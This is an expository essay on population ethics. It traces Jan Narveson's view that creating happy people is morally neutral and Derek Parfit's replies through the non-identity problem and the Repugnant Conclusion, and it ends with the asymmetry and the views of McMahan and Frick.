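# Narveson and Parfit on whether making happy people is good

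## Narveson's case that creating happy people is neutral

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will exist, who they will be and how well they will live. One of its central disputes is whether creating a happy person is good in itself. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that we morally ought to make people happy but have no moral reason to make more happy people. Derek Parfit replied to him by name in *On Doing the Best for Our Children* (1976) and again, at greater length, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit also rejected the opposite view, that more happiness is always better, though readers often cast him as its champion. He looked for a theory that would avoid the faults of both views.

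### The objection about children

Utilitarianism is the theory that acts are right to the extent that they promote happiness. Narveson defended it against what he called a stock objection, that the theory requires us to have as many children as we can, so long as their happiness would exceed their misery. Critics count this against the theory, since hardly anyone thinks a couple does wrong by stopping at two children or having none. Narveson thought the objection had "a certain air of sophistry" and set out to find the fallacy.

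Henry Sidgwick had reached much the same conclusion in Victorian England, in *Methods of Ethics*, and accepted it, so it was not purely an invention of critics. He wrote that utilitarians should want as many people as possible, as long as growth does not lower average happiness. Where it does, they should want growth to continue until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness reaches its maximum.

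That product is the sum of everyone's happiness, and philosophers now call the position the total view. On this view, the better of two outcomes is the one with the greater sum of well-being, however many people share it. Its usual rival is the average view, on which the better outcome is the one with more well-being per person. Suppose the choice is between 100 people at level 10 and 150 people at level 8. The sums are 1,000 and 1,200, so the larger population is better on the total view but worse on the average view, since its average is 8 rather than 10. Parfit calls these the Impersonal Total Principle and the Impersonal Average Principle, "impersonal" because neither is about what would be good or bad for the people an act affects.

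In this literature, a "happy person" is shorthand for someone with a life worth living, meaning a life whose good outweighs its bad for the person who lives it. Frick (2014) uses the word this way in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* and deliberately leaves open what the good consists in, so the argument does not depend on whether well-being is pleasure or something else.

Parfit later described a test case he called the Happy Child. A couple could have a child whose life would be well worth living. Other people would on balance be no worse off, and the gains and losses for the couple would cancel out. On the total view, the child's own prospective happiness gives the couple a moral reason to have the child. Narveson denies this and holds the neutral view, that adding a happy person is morally neither good nor bad apart from the effects on others.

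### On whose account?

Narveson begins by separating two ways a birth may affect the general happiness. The direct effect is the child's own happiness, and the indirect effects are those on everybody else, such as the parents or the people who might one day benefit from the child's work. Narveson grants that a couple who knew their son would bring peace to the world would have a good reason to have him, but that reason is the peace rather than his own happiness. He suspects that the objection to utilitarianism seems plausible because people confuse the two kinds of effect.

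A government can accept the neutral view and still care about population, because indirect effects can be large. Narveson assumes that an industrial civilisation is happier than a primitive one and needs a fairly substantial population to run. With too few people there are no concert halls or art galleries, but past some point population growth pushes farmers onto inferior land and people lose their solitude and their parks. He can think of only one situation in which there might be a duty to have children, where the existing populace will suffer unless it grows, and he thinks this exceedingly rare. Duties not to have children arise more easily on his account, for example where the child would be a burden on the public or, by an argument that has its own difficulties, where the child would be miserable.

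Narveson addresses the remaining effect, the direct one, by returning to the formula associated with Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, "the greatest happiness of the greatest number". He points out that the formula does not set two separate aims, the greatest happiness and the greatest number. He restates it as "everyone should be as happy as possible", then puts it into logical form as "for all persons x, x should be as happy as possible". A statement about all persons is equivalent to a conditional, here "if a person exists, he should be as happy as possible". Complying with a conditional does not require making its first half true. For example, a rule that every guest should have a chair is a reason to fetch chairs, but not to invite more guests.

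Narveson's argument is logically sound, but it is less secure as an account of what utilitarians believe or ought to believe. Sidgwick knew the formula, and he remarked that many utilitarians had overlooked the question of what to do when a larger population would have lower average happiness. If they overlooked it, the wording of Bentham and Mill can hardly settle it. Narveson has shown that a utilitarian need not be a totalist, but he still needs a reason to prefer his kind of utilitarianism to Sidgwick's.

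Narveson argues that, for a utilitarian, the sole ground of duty is the effect of our acts on other people, so for any duty, we must be able to say on whose account it arises. Nobody has a duty to eat jam just because he likes it. If an act doesn't change anyone else's happiness, as eating a candy bar normally doesn't, the agent may do as he likes.

If a couple were obliged to have a happy child, they could not name the child for whose sake they were obliged. Narveson argues that "Hiram Jones ought to be born" makes no sense, because either the name refers to someone, in which case it is already settled that Jones is born at some time, or it refers to nobody and is not a name. The couple could still argue that *someone* ought to be born because he would be very happy. To answer that argument, Narveson has to show that the birth of a happy child does not increase the general happiness.

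### The Fervians and the newborn child

Narveson imagines a kingdom called Fervia, whose king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly. His reason is that a city on Mars, full of extremely happy Martians, will soon become part of Fervia and raise the average. Narveson calls this "Balderdash". "Fervians" refers to the old population in the announcement, but to the old population plus the Martians in the conclusion. Logicians call this a fallacy of four terms, because using one word in two senses gives the argument four terms instead of the three it should have.

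He argues that the claim that a happy birth makes us happier rests on the same fallacy. Suppose that 100 people each live at level 1, for a total of 100 and an average of 1. A couple then have a child who will live at level 2. The total becomes 102, the number of people 101, and the average 102/101, or about 1.01. The average has risen only because the group has changed, and each of the original 100 people is as happy as before. If the child had lived at level 0.5, which is happy but below average, the average would have dropped to 100.5/101, or about 0.995, though none of the 100 would have become less happy.

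The example of the king counts against the claim that a higher average benefits people, but it counts less against the total view. The king is a fraud because he promises the Fervians something and gives them nothing. A totalist need not promise anybody anything, and claims only that the world now contains 102 units of happiness where it would have contained 100, which is true. So Narveson has to argue that more happiness matters only when it increases *somebody's* happiness. The only person left whose happiness might have increased is the child.

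Narveson argues that the question of whether a child is better off for having been born has no sensible answer. It asks whether the child is "happier as a result of being born", and "happier" compares two states. The child was not less happy before he was born, and there is no alter ego who missed out, so his happiness has not increased. Since nobody else's has either (indirect effects aside), Narveson concludes that there is no moral reason to bring the child into existence.

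Parfit distinguishes two arguments here that Narveson had run together. The first is that we cannot compare the child's life with non-existence. This would also apply to rescue. A surgeon who saves a patient has not made him happier than he would otherwise have been, because otherwise he would have been dead. A morality of benefits to people looks inadequate if it cannot count saving a life as a benefit. The second argument is that when a couple do not conceive, there is no person whom they failed to conceive, whereas a rescuer who walks away has failed to save someone. Parfit accepts this contrast for the sake of argument, but thinks it shows at most that remaining childless harms nobody. If the couple do conceive, there is a child, and one can say that the act affected him.

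Narveson has a fair answer to the half of Parfit's objection that concerns rescue. The patient has two possible lives, a shorter one and a longer one, and we can compare those without putting any value on being dead. A child who is never conceived has no shorter life to compare with a longer one. The other half of the objection is harder to answer. In 1984 Parfit added that coming into existence can be *good* for someone without being *better* for him than the alternative. Anyone who accepts this can agree that there is no comparison to make and still hold that the child benefits. Narveson's point about the missing comparison does not settle whether only improvements count as benefits.

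### Smart's two universes

Totalists can avoid looking for a beneficiary by claiming only that the world is better with more happy people in it. J. J. C. Smart, whom Narveson described as one of the few thorough-going utilitarians then at work, posed a choice between two universes in a 1961 book and repeated it in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). One universe contains a million equally happy beings, and the other contains two million who are just as happy. The total happiness doubles but the average stays the same, so the average view ranks the two universes equally. Smart "cannot help feeling a preference" for the larger one, and invites the reader, as a humane and sympathetic person, to share it. He admits that he would not know how to argue with someone who felt differently. He also notes that he is not applauding the population growth of his own day, since people on an overcrowded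 planet are typically less happy.

Narveson replies that Smart does not know how to argue with such a person because there is no moral argument to be had. He thinks the size of population one prefers is purely a matter of taste, and so is having children, apart from any indirect effects. People who think their liking for large populations gives them a duty to enlarge the population are claiming a duty to please themselves, which repeats the mistake about jam. Narveson also argues that moral reasons presuppose people who can gain or lose. Adding people creates more occasions for duty, and he sees no duty to do that, any more than to make promises for the sake of keeping them.

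Narveson also tries, less successfully, to show that the total view has an absurd consequence. He imagines a universe in which everyone is perfectly happy through their own efforts, so nobody ever has a moral reason to help anyone. He thinks his opponent must rank it below a universe where many people could be made happier by others, and must rank that one below a universe with sufferers to relieve. But a totalist values happiness, not chances to do good, and so would not rank any universe with the same number of people above the one where everyone is perfectly happy.

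The appeal to taste is more serious, but it assumes what Smart disputes. Smart presents his preference as the attitude of a benevolent person looking at two whole universes. To dismiss it as mere taste, one must already believe that benevolence, in so far as it is moral, responds only to how particular people fare. Parfit attributed this belief to Narveson and called it the person-affecting restriction, the claim that the part of morality about well-being must be explained by what is good or bad for the people our acts affect.

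Parfit shows the appeal of Narveson's view with a passage from Mackay's book *The Technology of Happiness*, which compares sentient beings to boilers. Mackay wrote that justice will pick the beings that convert resources into happiness most efficiently, just as an engineer picks the boilers that convert fuel most efficiently. Someone might understandably recoil from this. On Narveson's view, as Parfit summarises it, happiness is good because it is good for people, and the happiness in people's lives does not make their existence good.

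To reach neutrality, Narveson needs both the restriction and the claim that creating a person cannot benefit that person, which the missing comparison is meant to support. Parfit warned in 1976 that without this claim, the person-affecting approach may lead back to the total view, since every extra happy person would count as one more person benefited. Parfit thought the claim open to challenge, but he granted it in that paper so that he could argue against Narveson on other grounds.

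### The slogan of 1973

Most people know Narveson's position from a sentence he published six years after his original article, in *Moral problems of population*: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people" (Narveson, 1973). Pummer's *Adding Happy People* places the sentence on page 80 of that paper, which appeared in the journal *The Monist*. The sentence does not occur in the 1967 article, but looking back in 2017, Narveson described that article's main point in nearly the same terms.

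McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, credits Narveson with the phrase "Total View" for the opposing position, and identifies two of its implications that Narveson wanted to avoid. The first is that population growth could be an improvement even if it left everyone worse off than anyone had been before. The second is that remaining childless would normally be wrong.

In 1967 Narveson was interpreting a doctrine, but by 1973 he was starting from his view that morality is about how we treat whatever people there are. Suppose a couple decide not to have a child who would be perfectly happy. "Nobody misses anything", Narveson writes, except those whose lives the child would have brightened. He is neutral only about the decision to create a person. If the couple do have the child, they must care about its welfare as they would about anyone else's.

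The 1973 paper also contains Narveson's best reason for denying that the world should contain as much happiness as possible. He argues that we should promote people's happiness because they are people and that is the way to treat people, not because happiness is a nice thing to have around. He leaves questions about what is valuable in itself to aesthetics. One person may like a world of barren wastelands and rugged mountains with a small, hardy populace, while another may like a world of cities full of varied people with diverse customs. The world of cities contains more happiness, but Narveson finds it "simply odd" to count this as a reason for thinking it morally better. He finds it repulsive to suppose that a community's goodness depends on its size, as if America were a happier country than Canada because it has so many more people.

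The remark about Canada is a little unfair, because "a happier country" ordinarily means one whose people are happier on average, and a totalist can use the phrase that way too. But the point behind the remark doesn't depend on the example. If happiness matters because the people who have it matter, it is hard to see who has a complaint when there is less happiness only because there are fewer people.

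Ordinary opinion largely supports Narveson. In 1994, John Broome considered a couple who remain childless because their own lives will go better that way. Few people would think the couple are acting wrongly. Broome observed that we think they had no positive reason to have a child, rather than a reason that their own good outweighed. This judgment might reflect only a reluctance to interfere with people's decisions about parenthood, and not a view about the value of happy lives. Another of Broome's examples, which Frick quotes, avoids that complication. Safer roads save lives, and the people they save go on to have descendants, whose total well-being is generally far greater than that of the people saved. Yet we routinely ignore the descendants' well-being when we judge the value of road safety. Broome did not want to reach this result. After almost fifteen years of arguing against the neutral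 intuition, he admitted that he still felt its pull.

### People who do not exist yet

When Narveson writes that moral reasons depend on "the existence of persons" who would gain or lose, he need not mean their *present* existence. He had already pointed out that the name "Hiram Jones" refers to Jones whenever Jones may live, including in the future. Milton Goldinger, another contributor to the debate, read Narveson in 1973 as holding that we should limit our moral concerns to existing people. Parfit corrected Goldinger in a note, remarking that if this were Narveson's view, there would be no need to add his own criticism of it.

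Suppose a builder leaves a balcony railing loose, and thirty years later it gives way under a child who would have existed whether or not the builder had tightened it. The child is worse off than he would otherwise have been. Narveson's view does not excuse the builder on the ground that the child was not yet born when he left the railing loose. As Parfit notes, Narveson explicitly claims in the 1973 paper that future people have rights. As Parfit reconstructs it, however, the view does presuppose that these people's existence does not depend on the act that harms or benefits them.

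## Parfit's reply from choices that change who will exist

The builder's loose railing injures a child who would have existed whether or not the builder had tightened it. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit asked what Narveson's view implies when the act that does the damage also determines who will exist to suffer it. He was arguing against both Narveson and Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian who had proposed his own way to avoid the total view.

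### The woman who could wait two months

A woman who is hoping to conceive finds out that she is ill, and that a child conceived now would be born with a disability. In two months the illness will have passed, and she could conceive a child without the disability. Suppose she doesn't wait. Most people would think she chose badly, and the natural explanation is that she harmed her child.

Parfit argues that this explanation is false. The child cannot truly say that he would have been born later and healthy if his mother had waited, because she would then have had a different child, from a different pair of cells. Some philosophers think a person could have come from other cells if the result was enough like him, but even on their view the later child would have been someone else, because children conceived two months apart are as unlike as ordinary siblings. So this child's only alternative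 to being disabled was never existing, and Parfit assumes that his life is worth living. A surgeon who removes a leg to save a patient's life does not harm the patient in any sense that matters morally, and the mother likewise does not harm her son by giving him the only life he could have had.

The non-identity problem is that a choice can lower the quality of future lives without being worse for anyone, because it also changes who is born.

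One could still criticise the woman for the effects on her husband or her other children. Parfit therefore adds a case in which the effects on other people favour the worse choice. A community can adopt a Short Term Policy or a Long Term Policy. Under the Short Term Policy, the quality of life would be slightly higher for the next three generations, lower for the fourth, and much lower for several generations after that. The choice would also affect whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit notes that even a fuel crisis changes the timing of many conceptions. He supposes that nobody in the fourth and later generations under the Short Term Policy would have existed under the Long Term Policy. If their lives are worth living, the Short Term Policy is worse for nobody who ever lives, and it is better for people alive now. The principle that we should affect people for the better therefore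 implies that the community should choose it.

Parfit found the reasoning behind this recommendation more disturbing than the recommendation itself. Someone who thinks that distant generations matter less, or that we have special duties to our own children, could weigh the later collapse and still choose the Short Term Policy. Narveson's principle, by contrast, "gives to the further future no weight". The rights that Narveson grants future people don't help here, because over several generations most large policies change who will be born.

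### Narveson's rule about the happier child

Parfit agrees that, in one sense, the woman's child would be worse off born now than born later, so the argument can look like a quibble. But this is the sense in which children are taller now than they were a hundred years ago, which doesn't compare any particular child with himself. The principle could be rewritten to forbid making "the resulting people" worse off than the resulting people would otherwise have been, whoever they are. Parfit thought this was a cheat, because it gives the woman the right advice only by treating all her possible children as one actual person.

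Rewriting the principle is harder still when the choice affects how many people there will be. Singer proposed comparing only as many people as would exist whichever policy is chosen, picking the best-off people from the larger population. Suppose population A has 100 people at an average level of 90. Population B has 200 people, the luckier half at 95 and the rest at 55, for an average of 75. Population C has 400, the luckier half at 80 and the rest at 40. By this test, B is better than A, because B's best-off 100 people average 95 rather than 90. C is better than B, because C's best-off 200 average 80 rather than 75. But A is better than C, because A's people average 90 and C's best-off 100 are at 80. Singer hoped that such circular rankings would not arise in practice. Parfit replied that his version of the case is not far-fetched, since it assumes only that some people are luckier than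 others and that population growth lowers the quality of life.

Narveson answered the case of the woman in a 1978 essay, *Future People and Us*, by adding a rule for parents. McMahan quotes the three principles in which Narveson summed up his revised theory:

1. We ought not to add people at the expense of those who otherwise exist, even if total well-being would rise.
2. We ought to add people if the benefit to everyone except the newcomer would exceed the cost to everyone including the newcomer, and no alternative without the addition would do better.
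3. Within those limits the decision belongs to the parents, but if they can choose which child to have, they should have the happier one, other things being equal.

Under the rule about the happier child, the woman should wait. McMahan objected that adopting this rule means abandoning the person-affecting restriction. If she ignores the rule, nobody is worse off than they would have been otherwise, so the restriction doesn't support the rule. Narveson saw this difficulty and pointed out that one person is worse off than another might have been. This is probably what troubles people about her choice, but it compares one person's life with someone else's, and the restriction was supposed to make such comparisons irrelevant.

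McMahan also found the rule incomplete. Suppose planners can bring about either of two groups with no members in common. The larger group would have more total happiness, and the smaller would have a higher average. Narveson's rule favours the happier group but doesn't specify whether that means the group with the higher total or the higher average. Narveson had already given up the average view, and he could hardly appeal to the total.

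Much later, Narveson seems to have kept the restriction but dropped the rule. In *Population and Having Children Now* (2017), he asks whether the expectation of bad results can count against producing a child, and answers no, again relying on the missing comparison. He treats a baby who would foreseeably have a horrible disease and soon die as a different case. He also thinks that parents act wrongly if they leave other people to bear the costs of a child, and that they have reasons of their own to plan ahead. By this time he had abandoned utilitarianism. He readily granted that the existence of people leading good lives is normally a good thing, but denied that it benefits those people.

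This is more consistent than his 1978 position, but it leaves Narveson with little to say against the Short Term Policy. He doubts that present people are depriving future people, since people create resources as well as use them. He may be right, but the policy is bad by stipulation, and optimism about resources doesn't explain what would be wrong with it.

### The Medical Programmes

Even someone who thinks the woman should wait might think her choice less serious than harming an existing child. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit isolates the question of whether it is less serious by imagining two rare conditions, J and K, that cause the same disability in children. Condition J affects a child whom a woman is already carrying, and a simple treatment prevents the damage. Condition K causes the disability if a woman has it when she conceives. Doctors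 cannot treat it, but it always disappears within two months.

A health service has planned two programmes and can afford only one. Pregnancy Testing would find the women with Condition J and treat them. Preconception Testing would find the women with Condition K and warn them to wait. Under either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the disability rather than with it. Neither could start for a year, so none of these children has yet been conceived, and the choice doesn't depend on the moral status of a foetus.

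If the service cancels Pregnancy Testing, 1,000 people a year will have the disability whom doctors would otherwise have cured. Cancelling Preconception Testing will result in just as many people with the disability, but these people would never have existed without the cancellation. Their lives are worth living, so the decision is not worse for any of them.

Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. He calls this the No-Difference View and supports it with an argument as well as an intuition. Suppose the two conditions are the only causes of the disability, which affects 2,000 children a year, and either programme would reduce that number to 1,000. Suppose also that the people whom doctors could have cured never learn this, so knowing it doesn't make the disability harder to bear. They are then no worse off than the people whom nobody could have cured. Since both programmes would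 leave the same number of people with the disability, the service should favour those it could cure only if they have a stronger claim. Parfit thinks they have no stronger claim and would merely be luckier.

A defender of Narveson can resist that last step. People who would have been cured have lost something through the decision, whether or not they know it, and the defender could argue that this loss strengthens their claim. But this would justify only some preference for Pregnancy Testing. Narveson's restriction implies that Preconception Testing does no good at all as far as the children are concerned, which is much harder to believe.

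Another response is that some choices wrong future people by violating their rights, even if they are not worse for those people. Parfit compares two mothers to show why this is not enough. Jane has a disease that will kill her painlessly at about forty, and any child of hers will have it too. Ruth's disease kills only males. She could pay for in vitro fertilisation to ensure she has a daughter, but she saves the money and has a son. Ruth's son has the same prospects as Jane's child and, presumably, the same rights. Yet the objection to Ruth's choice is stronger than the objection to Jane's because Ruth could have had a different child who would have lived longer, and her son's rights cannot explain this difference.

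### A dilemma for the restriction

Parfit used these cases to pose a dilemma for anyone who, like Narveson, rejects the total view because it is not about what is good or bad for particular people. The dilemma depends on whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person.

If causing someone to exist cannot benefit that person, the person-affecting restriction gives no objection to the woman who won't wait to conceive or to the Short Term Policy. To explain what is wrong with these choices, we need something like the principle that *Reasons and Persons* calls Q. According to Q, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, it would be bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q compares different people, so it is not person-affecting. Anyone who accepts Q can no longer reject the total view merely because it is impersonal.

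If creating someone can benefit them, the objection to the woman's choice is that she benefits the child she has less than she could have benefited another child. This objection appeals only to what is good for people, as the restriction requires. But the restriction then also allows what Parfit calls the Wide Total Principle, on which the best outcome is the one that gives people the greatest total of benefits. Two people who each get forty extra years of good life together gain more than one person who gets fifty. In the same way, a large population with modest lives can together gain more from existing than a smaller population with better lives. The principle restates the total view in person-affecting terms, so the complaint that totalists treat people like Mackay's boilers no longer applies. Parfit remarks that this makes the view harder to reject, because it is easier to deny that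 more happiness would be better than to deny that benefiting people more would be better.

Narveson would say that the second half of the dilemma does not arise, because nobody gains by being created. In 1976 Parfit had pointed out that if the reason is that life cannot be compared with non-existence, then saving a life is no benefit either. An appendix to *Reasons and Persons* considers two tests for a benefit. One might require that a benefit leave someone better off than he would otherwise have been at that time. A rescue fails this test if being dead is not a state in which one can be badly off. To avoid this result, one might require only that the act be better *for* him. A rescue passes this weaker test, since dying would have been worse for him. Creation still fails, since never existing would not have been worse for anyone.

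Parfit asks why we should stop relaxing the test at that point. Creation is the only event that could not have been worse for the person if it hadn't happened, so it may be a peculiar benefit rather than no benefit. It can be good for someone without being better for him than never existing. If saving a person's life just after it started benefits that person, Parfit thinks he need not deny that starting it did too. Narveson could still insist that rescue and creation are different, and Parfit claims only that his own belief is defensible.

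The restatement of the total view also depends on how large the benefit of being created is. Narveson, following L. W. Sumner, suggested that conception contributes only a small part of a person's happiness, and that most of it comes later from parents and others. Sumner compared this to an election in which a candidate needs 100 votes and gets exactly 100, so that no single voter deserves credit for the whole victory. McMahan replied that if one vote were taken away, the candidate would lose the whole election. Someone might have to choose between conceiving a very happy child and giving an existing person a modest benefit. If conception is credited with only a fraction of the child's happiness, the modest benefit could count for more, although choosing it would mean losing all the happiness of the child's life. McMahan concluded that conception benefits a person by the whole balance of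 good over bad in his life. If so, the Wide Total Principle ranks outcomes exactly as the total view does.

One could accept that creation benefits people without becoming a totalist, by caring about the average benefit instead. Parfit rejected the average view, partly because of a case he called the Two Hells. In one hell, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million suffer equally great agony for fifty years minus a day. The average life is slightly less bad in the second hell, so the average view ranks it as better.

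### Why Parfit was not a totalist

Parfit did not accept the total view. His reason was the Repugnant Conclusion, the implication that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. In *Reasons and Persons* the smaller population has at least ten billion people. Suppose that level 0 is where life stops being worth living:

| Outcome | People | Level of each life | Total well-being |
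|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 | 1 trillion |
| B | 20 billion | 76 | 1.52 trillion |
| Z | 2 trillion | 1 | 2 trillion |

On the total view, B is better than A, and Z is the best of the three. Any population of more than a trillion people at level 1 would be better than A on this view. Parfit asks us to imagine that every life in Z is drab and has very little happiness in it. He compares Z to a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop of milk but together hold more milk than a few full bottles.

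Nobody will ever have to choose between A and Z, but only because we lack the resources for Z. Parfit didn't think this made the comparison unfair, since we can imagine a life barely worth living and we can imagine very many such lives.

He therefore wanted a new account of our reasons to benefit people, which he called Theory X, that would solve the non-identity problem and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. On one candidate, both the quality of lives and the quantity of well-being have value, but the value of quantity has an upper limit. If one extra life adds 1 unit of value, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, the sum never reaches 2, however many lives there are. Parfit supposes that with ten billion people, the value of quantity is already so close to its limit that the extra people in B or Z could not make up for the drop in quality.

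Suffering poses a problem for the view that the value of happiness has a limit. The badness of suffering can have no such limit, because it would be monstrous to say that one more person's agony hardly matters when so many others are already in agony. But then a vast population with lives much better than ours could be worse than ten billion people living as we do, merely because each of those better lives contains some intense suffering. Parfit called this the Ridiculous Conclusion. To avoid it, he proposed that suffering in an extra life does not make the outcome worse if that life is worth living as a whole. This further complicated his candidate for Theory X, which he had hoped might be simple.

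### Being created as a benefit

Parfit returned to the non-identity problem in an unfinished draft that he submitted on 1 January 2017, the day before he died. McMahan edited it for publication as *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (Parfit 2017). In it, Parfit says that he had made "a bad mistake" in answering the problem with impersonal principles such as Q. He now held that a person who comes to have a life worth living receives an "existential benefit". He argued that just as friendship is good in itself, and not only because loneliness is worse, a good life can be good for the person who has it even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

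Parfit's new solution is the Wide Principle, which holds that an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have benefited the people who would then have existed. A woman might conceive a child who will live to forty when, by waiting two months, she could have had a different child who would live to eighty. Her choice is not worse for the child she has, but it is in one way worse because it gives a smaller benefit than she could have given.

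Parfit had once assumed that most people would accept the No-Difference View, but he conceded that this was "not yet true". Many people preferred a compromise on which existential benefits count, but for less than making an existing life better. He argued that this compromise ranks outcomes in a circle. In outcome A, Tom lives to 60 and Dick to 80. In B, Tom lives to 80 and Harry to 60. In C, Dick lives to 60 and Harry to 80. Moving from A to B gives Tom 20 more years, and if that counts for more than the difference between Dick's 80 years and Harry's 60, B is better than A. By the same reasoning, C is better than B because Harry gains 20 years, and A is better than C because Dick does. On the Wide Principle, all three are equally good, since each contains one life of 80 years and one of 60.

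In the draft, Parfit also revises his treatment of the Repugnant Conclusion. He thinks he was wrong in 1984 to reject the person-affecting version of the total view merely because its conclusion was implausible, and that he should have combined it with a second principle. The result is the Wide Dual Principle, on which an outcome is in one way better if it benefits people more in total, and in another way better if it benefits each person more. He compares a million people at level 1,000 with a hundred billion at level 1. The larger population receives a hundred times as much benefit in total, but each of its members receives a thousandth as much. Parfit judges the smaller population better because the benefit to each person matters more.

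That judgment does not settle the comparison if the larger population grows. With a hundred trillion people at level 1, the total would be 100,000 times that of the smaller population, while the gap between individual lives would stay the same. The Dual Principle assigns no weights, so it does not determine whether a large enough total could outweigh that gap. Parfit acknowledged that he had not fully escaped the Repugnant Conclusion. To block it, he also needed to believe that no increase in the sum of benefits can make up for a great loss in the quality of people's lives if the benefits come in lives of much lower quality. He wrote that he had started to defend this belief elsewhere, and the draft ends there.

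## Whether the neutral view is consistent

Parfit's final view was that a good life benefits the person who lives it, so a couple have some reason to have a happy child. People who side with Narveson deny this, but nearly all of them also think it would be wrong to have a child who would suffer terribly. It isn't obvious why a child's misery should give its parents a reason not to have it if its happiness gives them no reason to have it.

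### The Wretched Child and the Happy Child

Parfit posed the problem in 1984 with a pair of cases. In the Happy Child, a couple could have a happy child without leaving anyone worse off overall. In the Wretched Child, a woman knows that any child she has will be so ill that his life will be worse than nothing. He will never develop, he will live for only a few years, and nobody will be able to relieve his pain completely.

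Almost everyone agrees that the woman should not have the Wretched Child, mainly because of what his life would be like. Many people also think that the couple have no moral reason to have the Happy Child. These two judgments make up what McMahan named the asymmetry, the view that a child's foreseeable misery is a reason not to create it, but its foreseeable happiness is no reason to create it.

Narveson already saw the difficulty in 1967. He had just argued that nobody is happier as a result of being born, and he admitted that a duty not to have miserable children would then "look rather peculiar". His defence of the duty relies on its logical form. The duty to relieve suffering is that, for each person, if that person is suffering, we should reduce the suffering. "If F, then G" is equivalent to "either not F, or G", so we comply if either the person is not suffering or he is and we help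 him. We break the duty only if someone exists who is suffering and whom we have failed to help.

Suppose we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible. If Jones has no son, he isn't failing to make a son happy, so he has broken no duty. But if the Smiths have a child with a painful hereditary disease, their child is miserable and they could have prevented this. Narveson also compared having children to making promises. We must keep our promises, but that doesn't mean we must make as many as possible.

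Narveson's logic is sound, but his result depends on which duties he assumes, and all of them begin with "for each person". Someone could instead propose a duty to ensure that there are happy people. A couple could break that duty by remaining childless, even though they would have failed no particular child. Narveson excludes such duties because he thinks every duty arises on somebody's account, so his defence depends on that claim.

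He also notices that a duty to make everyone as happy as possible would forbid too much. Parents would break it by having any child who would foreseeably be less happy than possible, and he asks "of how many people can't this be foreseen?" He concludes that utilitarians have no such duty. Yet earlier in the same article he restated utilitarianism as "everyone should be as happy as possible." To keep the asymmetry without forbidding nearly all births, he needs a strict duty about misery and a weaker one about happiness, and that difference doesn't follow from the logic of conditionals.

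### McMahan's missing victim

McMahan objected that the asymmetry doesn't fit the rest of Narveson's theory. If creating someone can neither benefit nor harm him, then the woman does not harm the Wretched Child by having him. Narveson had accepted this, writing that if you cannot make someone happy by bearing him, you cannot make him miserable by bearing him either. He added that parents in a slum would still inflict misery on a child by underfeeding it and exposing it to disease and filth. But parents whose child has an incurable hereditary disease may not mistreat the child in any such way. The theory therefore explains why the couple need not have the Happy Child, but not why the woman should not have the Wretched Child.

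Parfit had made a similar point against Singer in 1976. Singer tried to explain why conceiving a miserable child is wrong by appealing to the effects on other people. The parents would later be obliged to commit infanticide for the child's sake, and infanticide tends to affect others badly. Parfit replied that a hospital might keep the child alive, and that studying it might slightly advance medical research. The effects on other people could then be good on balance, and Singer would have to say that the child's own misery did not count.

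McMahan suspected that Narveson was really relying on the idea that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some actual person, whom McMahan calls a complainant. The Wretched Child can complain if the woman has him, but nobody can complain if the couple do not have the Happy Child. This explains the whole asymmetry, but only if Narveson gives up the claim that creation cannot harm, since the Wretched Child's complaint is that he was created. It also brings back the non-identity problem. If a woman refuses to wait two months and has a disabled child whose life is worth living, nobody has a complaint, so on this view she has done nothing wrong.

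Narveson's own formula, that duties are always duties *to* someone, fits the asymmetry even less well. If the woman does her duty by remaining childless, there is nobody she owed it to. McMahan suggested that Narveson needed a different claim, that *breaking* a duty always wrongs someone.

Parfit thought that something like the complainant idea would be the best explanation of the asymmetry if one could accept it. He called his version the Narrow Principle. It allows that being created can be good or bad for a person, and ranks an outcome as worse than another if it is worse for, or bad for, the people who exist in it. Parfit showed that this can lead to a contradiction. Suppose that in one outcome Jack has a life much worse than nothing and Jill never exists, while in a second outcome Jill has such a life and Jack never exists. The first outcome is bad for Jack and not good for Jill, so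 it is worse than the second. By the same reasoning, the second is worse than the first.

Frick gives a version in which the suffering is unequal. We must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Surely we should create J. But if only actual people's complaints count, then whichever one we create, we have acted wrongly and the other choice would have been right.

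Narveson could avoid the contradiction by speaking only of duties, not of which outcome is worse. Both choices would then break a duty, which is unfortunate but not impossible. He would still have to explain why we should choose 25 years of agony over 50. Because J and K are different people, he would have to compare one person's life with another's, which the person-affecting restriction does not allow.

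### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick, whose dissertation committee included Parfit, tries to defend the asymmetry and solve the non-identity problem together. He thinks earlier attempts failed because they asked *whose* well-being matters, for example whether only that of existing people does, instead of *how* well-being matters. Utilitarians treat it as something to promote, so for them creating a happy person is as good as adding the same amount of happiness to an existing life. Frick points out that we don't treat other values this way, since nobody thinks we should create more people so that they can treat one another justly.

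Frick holds that a person's well-being matters because the person matters, and that a person matters because of properties such as having a good and being able to choose ends. Only people who exist have properties. So if someone never exists, her lack of happiness is no cause for moral concern. Frick infers that the happiness she would have had was not in itself a moral reason to create her.

Frick develops Narveson's comparison with promises to explain why misery is different. If you know you won't be able to walk a friend's dog tomorrow, you have a reason not to promise to do it, but being able to walk it is not in itself a reason to promise. Similarly, a climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason not to climb Everest, but owning a mask is not a reason to climb it. Frick says that promising, climbing and creating a person each make a "normative standard" apply. We have reason to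 avoid outcomes that fail the standard, but no reason to prefer an outcome that meets it to one where it doesn't apply. For a new person, the standard is a life at least worth living.

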